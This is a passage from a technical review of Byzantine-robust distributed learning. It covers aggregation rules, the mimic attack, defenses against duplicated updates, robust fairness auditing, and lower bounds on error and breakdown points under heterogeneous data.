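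Chen and colleagues also prove a version for training. For any rule that tolerates $\hat f$ Byzantine workers, there are losses satisfying G-dissimilarity for which the squared gradient of the honest loss, averaged over a long run, is at least $\hat f G^2/(n - \hat f)$ even when every worker is honest. The only exception is a learning rate that happens to leave the model where it started. In the five-worker example, G² is 0.96 and the formula gives 0.64, which is the square of −0.8, the gradient at which training stopped.

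These are worst cases, and ordinary data could be kinder. To see what happens in practice, Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. They varied $\hat f$ from 0 to 7 and the heterogeneity from a Dirichlet α of 0.1 (high) to 10 (low). In some runs all the workers were honest, and in others four of them sent random noise. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

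| Tolerated number $\hat f$ | No attackers, α = 10 | No attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 65.61 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 79.63 | 53.01 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 77.93 | 48.47 | 54.58 |
| 7 | 77.87 | 43.38 | 43.69 |

Without attackers, raising $\hat f$, the number of attackers the rule tolerates, from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by about two points when the workers' data were similar and by 22 points when they were very different. But when four workers sent noise and the rule tolerated only two, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers therefore has to choose between accepting a moderate loss of accuracy and risking a total one. Chen and colleagues advise keeping $\hat f$ as low as possible, but never below the true number of attackers.

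At α = 0.1 and every tolerance of four or more in the table, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the attackers' random noise often supplied the most extreme values, so trimming removed it instead of honest gradients. With a tolerance of four and no attackers, all eight values that the rule dropped in each coordinate came from honest workers. Attackers who chose their vectors more carefully would do more damage than this noise.

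### Workers with rare data

Robust averaging does the most harm to workers whose data are unlike any other worker's. If one children's hospital trains a model with many adult hospitals, its gradients will often be outliers, and a robust rule may discard much of what the model could learn about children. The children's hospital would then receive a model that works well mainly for adults.

The server cannot reliably identify such workers by their loss either. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied federated training in which some workers had rare data and others had wrong labels. Both groups had higher losses than the rest. There was too little rare data for the model to fit it, and the model could not fit the wrong labels because models tend to learn the correct, common patterns first. Depending on how rare the data were and how many labels were wrong, either group could have the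 higher loss, and the two groups' ranges of loss could overlap completely.

On a collection of brain scans, Wu and colleagues found that a method meant to help workers with rare data gave more weight to workers with high losses, and so also to those with wrong labels. Adding a robust method reduced the weight of both groups. They therefore also measured how clearly the model's internal features separate a worker's examples into groups, which doesn't require labels. Rare data produce a high loss and poor separation, while wrong labels produce a higher loss than the separation would predict. This works for honest workers with bad labels, but it offers little protection against Byzantine workers, because each worker calculates the loss and the separation itself and could report false values.

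If wrong labels are the only threat, the server may not need a robust rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that robust rules are too conservative in this case, and that the plain mean has a better error bound when the workers' data differ enough. A worker with wrong labels still computes its gradient correctly from those labels, which limits how far it can pull the mean. The argument does not cover Byzantine workers in general, because they can send any vector and so pull the mean any distance.

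### Medians in fairness audits

The same difficulty arises outside training, wherever people combine reports from different populations. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies auditors who jointly check whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor sends the model its own queries and counts how often each group receives a positive decision. The auditors want to estimate the difference between the two rates. In one audit, a language model labeled online comments as toxic or not, and the auditors compared comments about Christians with comments about Muslims. The true difference was about 0.23 in absolute value.

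When 20 honest auditors drew queries from similar distributions (α = 100), the middle 90% of their individual estimates spanned 0.14. When the distributions were much less similar (α = 0.3), they spanned 1.81, almost the whole possible range from −1 to 1, and many auditors found a difference in the wrong direction. A median or trimmed mean then discards the estimates of honest auditors with unusual queries, whose data the audit needs to be representative.

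The plain mean of the estimates is also wrong here, because it gives equal weight to an auditor with thousands of queries about one group and an auditor with ten. If every auditor is honest, adding up their counts and calculating one difference from the totals gives the exact answer for their combined queries. But two dishonest auditors among 22 could shift that result enough to make the model look fair.

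Biswas and colleagues compared defenses when 23% of the auditors were dishonest. The robust aggregation rules' error reached 0.26, more than the whole difference in the audit of toxic comments, while their own method's error stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. These figures combine the effect of the attack with the effect of discarding honest auditors, so they do not show the size of the second effect on its own.

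In each round, the method compares an auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier counts, rather than with other auditors' counts, and gives the auditor less weight if they don't fit. An honest auditor with unusual queries keeps its weight because it is unusual in the same way every time. The attackers in the study changed their reports every round to cancel out the honest ones, which made them easy to detect. An attacker who reported the same false rates from the start would look just as consistent as an honest auditor, although a fixed number of queries per round would limit its influence.

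### Centered clipping and its radius

Centered clipping lost no accuracy on MNIST when the workers' data differed. It never discards a worker's update, and if the radius τ is large enough, it clips none of the updates and returns their mean.

The outcome therefore depends on the radius τ. If the server applies the rule repeatedly to the five numbers −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, the result settles at −1 + 2τ/3 for any radius up to 1.2, and at the mean of −0.2 for any larger radius. With a very small radius, the result is close to the median of −1. A large radius preserves more of the honest minority's influence, but it also lets f Byzantine workers move the result further, by up to fτ/n in each step.

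Centered clipping with a fixed radius $\tau$ can avoid the no-attack bound because its robustness coefficient is infinite. Suppose all honest workers send 0, the starting guess is 0, and $\hat f$ attackers send 1. The honest vectors have no variance, but the rule still moves away from 0 by $(\hat f/n)\min(1, \tau)$. The bound applies only to rules that would return 0 here.

A good radius has to be somewhat larger than the usual differences between honest workers. Those differences change during training, and the server cannot measure them reliably when some workers may be lying. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore later required robust rules to adapt to the variance without being told its size, which a fixed radius does not do. The 98.78% on MNIST is evidence that one radius was large enough to keep the rare digits, but not that it is small enough to stop an attack, because without attackers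 an infinite radius, which reduces the rule to the mean, does equally well.

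## The mimic attack

A median returns the majority's value even if the majority is slim, so an attacker can do harm by creating a majority where there was none. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, the f Byzantine workers choose one honest worker and send exact copies of its update every round. The server then receives f + 1 identical vectors, so that worker's data count f + 1 times.

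Every copy is an honest worker's true update. A test that examines each message separately, such as a limit on its length or its distance from the median, gives the same result for the copy and the original, so the server cannot reject one without rejecting the other. Comparing each worker's message with its own earlier messages doesn't help either, because a copy is as consistent over time as the original. If workers use all their data in every round, the server receives the same messages as it would if the f attackers were honest workers with the target's data.

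The harm depends on how much the target differs from the other honest workers. If every honest worker's exact gradient were the same, copies of a fixed target would only repeat its batch noise. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, the plain mean would be about as noisy as the mean of 11 honest workers instead of 20, and this noise would largely cancel over many rounds. When the data differ, the copies also pull the model toward the target's data in every round, which does not cancel.

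### A worked example

Suppose four honest workers send +1 and four send −1, so the honest mean is 0. Two Byzantine workers copy one of the workers that sent +1. The server now has six values of +1 and four of −1, and their mean is

$$\frac{6 - 4}{10} = 0.2.$$

The fifth and sixth of the sorted values are both +1, so the median is +1. A single copy would have been enough, because five of the nine values would then be +1.

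The geometric median is also +1. Krum, set to tolerate two Byzantine workers, returns +1 too, because each +1 has five identical values among its six nearest neighbors and scores 4, while each −1 has only three and scores 12. The trimmed mean returns 1/3.

In the earlier five-worker example, if worker i has the loss $(\theta - a_i)^2/2$, where $a_i$ is its number, the honest loss is lowest at θ = 0. If the Byzantine workers keep copying a worker with +1, the mean leads to θ = 0.2 and the median to θ = 1. The model at θ = 1 is the best one for half of the honest workers but the worst compromise between the two halves.

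Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar example with longer vectors, in which every coordinate of every honest vector is +1 or −1 at random. With 20 honest workers and 5 copies, six of the 25 vectors always share the target's value in each coordinate. That value has a majority if at least seven of the other 19 honest workers also have it, which happens with a probability of 92%. The coordinate-wise median is therefore almost the same as the target's vector. In simulations of this example, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all had larger errors than the plain mean at every Byzantine fraction and variance shown, though the geometric median did slightly better than the other two.

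### Why averaging resists this attack

Let $m_H$ be the mean of the n − f honest vectors and $x_*$ the target's vector. The mean of all n messages is

$$\frac{(n-f)\,m_H + f x_*}{n} = m_H + \frac{f}{n}(x_* - m_H).$$

The attack therefore shifts the mean by the Byzantine fraction times the target's distance from the honest mean. In the worked example this is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

The target is honest, so data heterogeneity and batch noise limit how far it can be from the honest mean. If its squared distance from the honest mean equals the variance of the honest vectors, the squared error of the mean over all workers is $(f/n)^2$ times that variance, or 4% of it with 5 Byzantine workers among 25. With the same numbers, no robust rule can guarantee a squared error below 33% of the variance, because κ is at least f/(n − 2f). The error of the mean is larger when the target is very unusual, and would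 reach 76% of the variance if the other 19 honest workers all sent the same vector and the target sent a different one.

With a fixed target, plain averaging is ordinary gradient descent on a loss that gives the target too much weight. The target's weight is 6/25, or 24%, instead of the 5% it would have among 20 honest workers. The other 19 honest workers still contribute to every step, so the model can learn from their data.

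The mean is still unsafe, because the formula for the shift holds for any vector, however large, that the Byzantine workers send in place of $x_*$. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule would send a huge vector against the mean and a copy of an honest worker's vector against a median.

### Choosing the target

Any honest worker can serve as the target, but some do more damage than others. Karimireddy and colleagues give a rule for choosing one. During roughly the first pass through the data, the attackers record the honest workers' updates $x_i^t$ and find the direction in which these vary most:

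$$z = \arg\max_{\|z\|=1} \sum_t \sum_{i \in H} \left( z^\top (x_i^t - \mu) \right)^2,$$

where μ is the mean of all the recorded updates. They then choose the worker whose updates, added up, extend furthest along this direction, either way:

$$i_* = \arg\max_{i \in H} \left| \sum_t z^\top x_i^t \right|.$$

Finding z exactly would require a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a large network. The attackers instead use Oja's method, which improves an estimate of z in every round and needs only the current updates and their mean.

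After this first phase, the attackers in the published procedure copy the worker with the largest $z^\top x_i^t$ in each round. The target can change, but the direction of the push stays the same. Choosing again each round also lets the attackers exploit batch noise by copying whichever worker's noise happens to point along $z$, so this version can cause a small bias even when all workers have the same data.

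A target at the very edge of the honest vectors has a disadvantage for the attacker, because a rule that discards outliers may discard it together with its copies. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, therefore choose an honest outlier that has other honest updates around it. For each honest worker i, they rank the honest vectors by distance from $x_i$, with rank 1 for the farthest. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of worker j's vector in this list, worker j's score is

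$$s_j = \|x_j - m_H\| \sum_{i \in H} \min(f, r_{ij}),$$

and the attackers copy the worker with the highest score. The first factor favors vectors far from the honest mean. The second is smaller for vectors that are among the farthest from many other workers.

Suppose five honest workers send 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and there are two Byzantine workers. The honest workers' scores are 25.6, 22, 12, 28 and 26.6, respectively, so the attackers copy 6, which has the highest score, instead of 7. This shifts the plain mean by 0.8, less than the 1.09 shift from copying 7.

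### The first test, on handwritten digits

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. All ten digits were about equally common in the dataset as a whole. In one version, the workers' data came from the same distribution. In the other, the experimenters sorted the images by digit and dealt them out in equal blocks, so that each of the 20 honest workers held mostly one or two digits. Training ran for 600 rounds without momentum. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

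| Rule | Same distribution | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centered clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

When workers had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule. With different data, it fell by half a percentage point under the mean and by 53 points under Krum. The order of the rules matches the simulations with random vectors, in which the geometric median also did better than Krum and the coordinate-wise median. However, the geometric median's accuracy varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about nine points.

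The attack may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because Krum and the medians can also fail without an attack when workers' data differ. The comparison with the mean is more informative because it shows that the twenty honest workers provided enough information to reach almost 93% despite the copies. Three of the four robust rules failed to use that information.

A model that learned from a single worker would recognize one or two digits and score about 10 or 20%. Krum scored 37%, which suggests that it selected different workers during training, perhaps because the attackers changed their target.

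Centered clipping did well because its radius of 10 kept it close to the mean, and attackers who copy an honest vector can't exploit a large radius because the vector isn't long enough.

### Comparisons with other attacks

Later experiments show that mimic is sometimes the worst attack and sometimes one of the mildest. Erbani and colleagues used 17 workers, up to 8 of them Byzantine, and compared mimic with four other attacks. These included label flipping, in which Byzantine workers compute gradients from wrong labels, and "a little is enough," which adds a small, hard-to-detect bias. They averaged accuracy over all of training, so their results also reflect how fast the model learned.

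On MNIST with fairly similar data (Dirichlet α = 3) and eight Byzantine workers, mimic was the mildest of the five attacks against all four aggregation rules, which still reached 90 to 92%. Label flipping reduced the geometric median to 1.4%. For the coordinate-wise median with eight Byzantine workers, accuracy in percent changed with heterogeneity as follows:

| Dirichlet α | Mimic | Label flipping |
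|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2 | 52.7 |
| 1 | 79.9 | 21.5 |
| 0.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 |

Eight copies and the original make nine identical vectors out of 17, so the coordinate-wise median returns the target's vector in every round. The table therefore shows how well a model can learn if each step uses only one worker's data. At α = 3, a single worker has examples of most digits, so the model learns well. At α = 0.3, a worker may have examples of only a few digits, and the mimic attack does almost as much damage as label flipping.

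Erbani and colleagues report that mimic was often the worst of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, whether rules were used alone or with bucketing or nearest neighbor mixing. On MNIST with α = 0.3 and eight Byzantine workers, it was also the worst for the geometric median with nearest neighbor mixing, at 18.6%.

Mimic did much less damage in experiments by Wang, Sheng and colleagues (*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, 2026). They propose a rule that repeatedly moves its estimate toward the vectors within a certain radius and ignores the rest. They compared it with six other rules under six attacks. On MNIST they used 20 workers, 5 to 7 of them Byzantine, and sorted 50 to 70% of the data by digit, spreading the remainder evenly.

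Krum was the only rule whose accuracy fell below 90% under the mimic attack. It averaged 65.00% with seven Byzantine workers and half the data sorted, and 60.11% with six Byzantine workers and 70% sorted. The standard deviations were 48 and 43 points, so the averages don't represent a typical run. For example, two runs at about 93% and one at 10% would produce roughly the first average and standard deviation.

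Other attacks did far more damage than mimic to most rules. In bit flipping, Byzantine workers reverse the sign of their gradients. This reduced the accuracy of a rule based on the Huber loss, a close relative of centered clipping, to 9.82%, which is no better than guessing, while the same rule never fell below 95% under mimic. Another attack sends a negative multiple of the honest mean. With seven Byzantine workers, an enlarged version of it reduced the coordinate-wise median to 57.84%, compared with 92.11% under mimic.

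On CIFAR-10, with 25 workers and 40% of the data sorted, mimic again hurt Krum most. With two Byzantine workers, Krum reached 36.35% accuracy under mimic and 52.62% when the attackers sent random noise. The other six rules stayed between 65 and 72% under mimic.

Wang and colleagues class mimic as "inlier noise," meaning false vectors no larger than honest ones. This helps explain why rules that average most of the vectors tolerate it well. The data also varied less between workers than in the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, because at least 30% of the MNIST images were spread evenly and every worker had examples of every digit, so any worker the attackers copied was less unusual. The training settings differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

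Because the ranking of rules depends so much on the attack, the library of González and colleagues scores each rule by its worst case. It records the highest accuracy that the rule reaches under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. The score depends on which attacks are tested, so leaving out mimic could make Krum look much safer than it is when workers' data differ greatly.

### Rejecting duplicate vectors

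The server can easily filter out exact copies. When workers use random batches, two honest workers will almost never send identical vectors with thousands or millions of coordinates, so the server can keep one vector from each group of identical ones and drop the rest. It doesn't need to know which one was the original, because the remaining vectors are exactly the honest updates.

Removing duplicate vectors is less safe when honest workers can send identical ones, for example because they hold the same data and use all of it in every round. In the worked example, the server would reduce the ten values to one +1 and one −1 and get the correct mean of 0, but only because the honest workers were evenly split. If six honest workers had sent +1 and two had sent −1, the honest mean would be 0.5, but the server would still get 0.

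A test for exact duplicates fails if the Byzantine workers add a little noise to their copies. If the two Byzantine workers in the example send 0.98 and 1.03 instead of 1, neither copy matches the original, but the mean is 0.201 and the median is 0.99.

The server could also drop vectors that are nearly identical, but it would need to choose a distance threshold. Two honest workers with the same data and independent batch noise of variance σ² send vectors whose squared distance is 2σ² on average. If an attacker adds independent noise of variance 2σ² to each copy, the copies are on average just as far from the original and even further from one another. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, this noise adds only 0.016σ² to the variance of the plain mean, compared with the 0.05σ² that batch noise contributes to the mean of 20 honest workers. The added noise therefore barely weakens the attack when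 heterogeneity is large compared with batch noise.

Encrypting the messages would stop Byzantine workers from reading the target's update and copying it in the same round. But an attacker with data similar to the target's can skip the copying and have its workers compute real gradients from their own random batches. The server cannot distinguish these workers from additional honest ones. A filter strict enough to remove them would also treat two honest children's hospitals with similar patients as one, and give their patients too little weight.

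## Why no algorithm can converge exactly

The mimic attack works because the Byzantine workers send copies of an honest worker's real updates. In the general impossibility proof, they instead follow the training procedure faithfully on made-up data. The server would receive exactly the same messages if that data were real.

### The argument in four premises

The proof rests on four premises:

1. The server knows that up to f workers may be Byzantine, but not which ones.
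2. A Byzantine worker may send any message, so it can send the gradients of any loss it likes.
3. The guarantee must hold for all honest losses that satisfy the limit on heterogeneity, including the least favorable ones.
4. The target is the minimum of the honest loss, in which every honest worker has equal weight.

Suppose there are ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and the model has a single parameter θ. Workers 1 and 2 report the gradients of (θ − z)²/2, which is lowest at z. Workers 3 to 10 report the gradients of θ²/2, which is lowest at 0. Workers 1 and 2 may be honest but have unusual data, in which case two of the others, say 9 and 10, are Byzantine and send the same gradients as the honest workers 3 to 8. Or workers 1 and 2 may be Byzantine and have made up the loss whose gradients they report.

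In both cases, the server starts from the same model and receives the same ten gradients, so it computes the same next model. The same happens in every later round. Even if every worker sent its entire loss function, the server would receive the same function from each worker in both cases. It must therefore return the same final model whether workers 1 and 2 are honest or not.

The correct answer, however, is not the same. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, the honest loss averages two losses that are lowest at z and six that are lowest at 0, so its minimum is at 2z/8 = z/4. If they are Byzantine, all eight honest losses are lowest at 0, and so is their average. The honest loss has a second derivative of 1 in both cases, so a model at distance d from the minimum has a loss d²/2 above the lowest possible. For four possible answers, this loss gap is:

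| Final model | Loss gap if workers 1 and 2 are honest | Loss gap if they are Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | z²/32 | 0 |
| z/8 | z²/128 | z²/128 |
| z/5 | z²/800 | z²/50 |
| z/4 | 0 | z²/32 |

The plain mean leads to z/5. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all lead to 0, because eight of the ten gradients are identical. The best answer in the worst case is z/8, the midpoint between the two minima, because any other model is farther from one of them. Even the midpoint leaves a gap of z²/128.

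### How the error depends on heterogeneity

The attackers would like z to be as large as possible, but the limit on heterogeneity restricts it. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, two of the eight honest gradients are θ − z and six are θ. Their variance is

$$\frac{2}{8} \cdot \frac{6}{8} \cdot z^2 = \frac{3z^2}{16}$$

at every model. A server that knew G² to be smaller than this could conclude that workers 1 and 2 were lying. The largest z that keeps both explanations possible therefore satisfies 3z²/16 = G², and the unavoidable loss gap is

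$$\frac{z^2}{128} = \frac{1}{128} \cdot \frac{16\,G^2}{3} = \frac{G^2}{24}.$$

For general n and f, and for losses with second derivative μ, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f} \cdot G^2.$$

With n = 10, f = 2 and μ = 1, this is 2/(8 × 6) = 1/24 of G², as in the example.

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help either. The server's random choices follow the same distribution in both cases, and for every model it could return, the average of the two loss gaps is at least z²/128. The expected gap is therefore at least z²/128 in one of the two cases. A server that chose 0 or z/4 with equal probability would have an expected gap of z²/64, twice the gap at the midpoint.

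The attackers have a better strategy than the one in the example. Suppose workers 1 and 2 again report a loss lowest at z, workers 9 and 10 report one lowest at −z, and the other six report one lowest at 0. Either pair could be Byzantine, so the honest minimum could be at z/4 or −z/4, and every answer is at least z/4 away from one of them. The heterogeneity is the same as before, but the unavoidable loss gap is four times as large, at z²/32, or G²/6.

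Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, express the limit as a distance between models instead of a loss gap, arguing that multiplying all losses by a constant changes the gap but not where the minimum is. Their condition compares the minimum for any n − f workers with the minimum for any n − 2f or more of those workers. If the two can be a distance ε apart, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than ε, so exact convergence is possible only if ε is zero. In the original example, leaving workers 1 and 2 out of a group of eight moves the minimum from z/4 to 0, so ε is z/4. The attack with z and −z causes this error.

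### The theorems for all algorithms

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about every optimization algorithm, including randomized ones. For any algorithm, there are smooth, strongly convex losses satisfying G-dissimilarity for which the expected loss gap is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

and the expected squared gradient of the honest loss is at least of order (f/n)G². The bound does not depend on how many gradients the workers compute or how long training runs.

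Their proof pairs the attack with a case in which nobody is Byzantine. In the ten-worker example, all ten workers would then be honest and the minimum would be at z/5 instead of z/4. The midpoint between z/5 and 0 leaves a gap of z²/200, and G² is 0.16z², so the unavoidable gap is G²/32. This is a little less than G²/24, but it means that an algorithm prepared for two Byzantine workers can be wrong even when there are none. (Their appendix gives the loss bound as (f/n)G²/(4μ). The factor of one half in the quadratic loss makes it 8μ, which doesn't change the order.)

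El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved an earlier impossibility result in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. They studied workers that train together without a trusted server, and proved that this task is equivalent to a simpler problem, which they call averaging agreement. Each worker starts with a vector, and the honest workers must approximately agree on one vector close to the average of their starting vectors. The error may be at most C times the largest distance between any two of those starting vectors.

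Learning is at least as hard as averaging. If each worker $j$ has the loss $\|\theta - x_j\|^2$, where $x_j$ is its starting vector, then the honest loss is lowest at the average of the honest vectors. An accurate learning algorithm would therefore also compute an accurate average, so any limit on averaging applies to learning too.

The limit follows from the same ambiguity. Suppose eight workers start with 0 and two with z. If the two are Byzantine, all the honest vectors are identical, so the result must be exactly 0. If the two are honest and two of the other eight are Byzantine, the result is still 0, but the honest average is z/4 and the largest distance is z, so C must be at least 1/4. In general, C is at least f/(n − f) when all messages arrive on time. In a network with unlimited delays, the bound doubles to 2f/(n − f). A worker there can't wait for every message, because Byzantine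 workers may never send theirs, so it may have to proceed without f of the honest messages.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure heterogeneity by the largest difference K between two honest workers' gradients, and their bound on the squared gradient is of order (f/n)²K². This is consistent with the (f/n)G² bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, although it looks weaker. If f is small compared with n and f honest workers differ from all the others by K, the variance G² is about (f/n)K², so both bounds are of order (f/n)²K².

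Shi and colleagues separate the error that remains after unlimited computation from the error that shrinks as the workers compute more gradients. All these bounds apply to the remaining error, so they can't be used to work out how fast an algorithm approaches its error floor.

### Different curvatures lower the breakdown point

In the examples so far, every loss has the same curvature. The variance of the honest gradients is then the same at every model, so B can be zero, and the breakdown point is 1/2. Allouah and colleagues proved that under (G,B)-dissimilarity the breakdown point is lower:

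$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

At or above this fraction, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error. This breakdown point is 1/3 for B² = 1, 1/4 for B² = 2 and 1/5 for B² = 3. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved convergence by assuming that f/n was at most of order 1/B², but they had not shown that such a limit was necessary.

The proof uses three groups of workers:

- f workers have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - z\|^2$.
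- n − 2f workers have the loss $\frac{1}{2K}\|\theta\|^2$, where K is a constant that makes the loss flat when it is large. (It is not the K of El-Mhamdi and colleagues.)
- f workers have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

The workers in the middle group are honest, and either of the other two groups may be Byzantine. Those two groups have steep losses, so whichever is honest shifts the honest minimum more than its size alone would.

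With ten workers, let workers 1 and 2 have the loss (θ − z)²/2, workers 3 to 8 the flatter loss cθ²/2, and workers 9 and 10 the loss θ²/2. Setting c = 1 gives the original example. If workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine, the honest minimum is at

$$\frac{2z}{2+6c} = \frac{z}{1+3c}.$$

If workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine, the minimum of the honest workers' average loss is at 0. If they are honest, the minimum moves from z/4 almost to z as c approaches zero, because the six flat losses hardly influence it and the two workers that may be Byzantine almost entirely determine it.

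B limits how flat the six losses can be. Far from the minimum, the two steep honest workers have gradients of about θ and the six flat ones have gradients of about cθ. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean approaches

$$\frac{3(1-c)^2}{(1+3c)^2},$$

and B² must be at least this large. The ratio is 0 when c = 1 and rises toward 3 as c approaches zero. If B² is 3 or more, c can therefore be as small as the attacker likes. If B² is 1, c must be at least about 0.15.

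G limits the distance z, but the limit becomes looser as c falls, because flat losses have small gradients even far from their minima. For B² = 3, the condition holds at every model as long as

$$z^2 \le \frac{8(1+c)}{3c}\,G^2.$$

Making the six losses flatter therefore also allows the two possible minima to be farther apart. This coupling between curvature and distance is the main step of the proof. With G = 1 and B² = 3, its effect is:

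| Curvature c of the six flat losses | Distance between the two possible minima | Unavoidable loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 51.5 | 83 |

The gap grows without limit because G and B allow ever more distant minima, not because the honest loss becomes unusually steep or flat; its curvature stays between 1/4 and 1 throughout. With two Byzantine workers among ten, f/n is 1/5, which is exactly the breakdown point for B² = 3.

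The general formula has the same explanation. If f of the n − f honest workers share the same nonzero gradient and the rest have zero gradient, the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is (n − 2f)/f. Once B² reaches this value, the assumption allows f honest workers to determine the minimum, and f Byzantine workers can impersonate them. The condition B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

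Below the breakdown point, the flat losses must keep some curvature, and the unavoidable error is finite. Allouah and colleagues prove that the loss gap is at least

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,(n-2f-B^2 f)}.$$

For two Byzantine workers among ten and μ = 1, this is G²/24 when B² = 0, G²/16 when B² = 1, G²/8 when B² = 2 and 1.25G² when B² = 2.9.

### From loss gaps to gradients

For a neural network, the usual target is a stationary point rather than a minimum, so the relevant error is the squared gradient of the honest loss. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the loss gap, so multiplying the bound above by 2μ gives

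$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{4\,(n-2f-B^2 f)}.$$

The curvature μ cancels. In the original ten-worker example, the gradient at the midpoint is ±z/8, so its square is z²/64 = G²/12, which matches the formula for B = 0.

The bound applies to algorithms for nonconvex losses because "nonconvex" in these theorems means that the losses need not be convex. Such algorithms, including those designed for neural networks, must still handle the quadratic losses in the proof, and they can't do better than the bound on those. They may do much better on a particular neural network, so the theorem doesn't imply that every network has an error floor of this size.

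These bounds all cover every algorithm, so they can be lower than the error gradient descent can achieve with a given aggregation rule. In the ten-worker example, a rule with a finite robustness coefficient must lead to 0 and can't return the midpoint. Ruan and colleagues derive separate lower bounds that depend on κ.

### The test with single-digit workers

Allouah and colleagues looked for a breakdown point below 1/2 in practice. They trained a logistic regression model for 500 rounds on a tenth of MNIST, with ten honest workers that each held images of a single digit. They added one to nine Byzantine workers, which attacked by sign flipping, or sending the negative of a gradient. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Before aggregating with each of these, they applied nearest neighbor mixing, which replaces every vector with the average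 of the vectors closest to it.

All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This threshold is approximate because every run had ten honest workers, so the Byzantine share rose from 23% with three Byzantine workers to 29% with four. According to the paper's main text, the failure occurs above one quarter, but according to its appendix, it occurs even before that point.

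The experiment confirms that common robust rules can fail when far fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, even with a simple model and a simple attack. Earlier theory, which put the breakdown point at 1/2, did not predict this. But the experiment does not confirm the formula 1/(2 + B²), because the formula gives a breakdown point of 1/4 only if B² = 2, and Allouah and colleagues did not show that this was true for these data.

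Their estimates of G and B for a similar MNIST task can't settle this, because they searched only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f. Any B² below that limit puts the breakdown point above the fraction of Byzantine workers being tested, so this procedure could not have predicted a failure.

Logistic regression on MNIST satisfies G-dissimilarity with some large G, so B can be 0. The theorem then gives a breakdown point of 1/2 rather than 1/4, and any rule with a finite κ has a finite error floor below that point. The failures are therefore better understood as an error floor so high that the model was useless, not as unbounded error.

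The rules may also have contributed. Gradient descent with a robust rule has a guarantee only while κB² is below 1. That guarantee reaches the breakdown point only if κ has its lowest possible value, f/(n − 2f), and Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieved it. A better rule might have tolerated more Byzantine workers. But the researchers tried only one attack, and a stronger one might have succeeded with fewer Byzantine workers.

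The least-squares test described earlier succeeded with three Byzantine workers among ten, using the same mixing step and the trimmed mean, so one quarter is not a general threshold either.

### Unknown identities

Denying some of the four premises weakens the argument more than denying others. The first premise is that the server doesn't know which workers are honest. Verifying who sent each message doesn't give it this knowledge, because a verified sender can still be dishonest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues allow honest workers to verify the sender of every message, and their bounds still hold. In the ten-worker example, workers 1 and 2 have the same names and the same records in both cases, so the server can't use either to tell the cases apart.

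Keeping a record of each worker's past gradients helps against batch noise. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that any algorithm that ignores which worker sent which vector must have an error floor from noise alone. Momentum avoids this floor because it uses those records. But it can't remove a difference between datasets. A longer record of worker 1's gradients only confirms that its loss is lowest at z.

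The premise fails if the server has trustworthy data of its own, because it could then estimate the honest gradient and give less weight to workers whose gradients differ from its estimate. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because a clean dataset is often unavailable. The server's data would also have to represent the data of all the honest workers. If workers 1 and 2 are children's hospitals and the server's clean records come only from adults, the server would give these two workers less weight even though they are honest.

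### Arbitrary messages

The proof barely uses the second premise, because all ten workers send correct gradients of simple losses. Suppose each worker holds one number y and has the loss (θ − y)²/2. Workers 1 and 2 then only need to claim that their number is z instead of 0. Even if the server could verify every gradient computation, but not the data behind it, the same two possibilities would remain.

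Restricting the attackers to false data can therefore lower the error floor but not remove it. For example, if every number must lie in a known range, that range limits how large z can be. The plain mean can be a reasonable choice when the attackers can only change labels, but in the ten-worker example it still leads to z/5, which is wrong in both cases.

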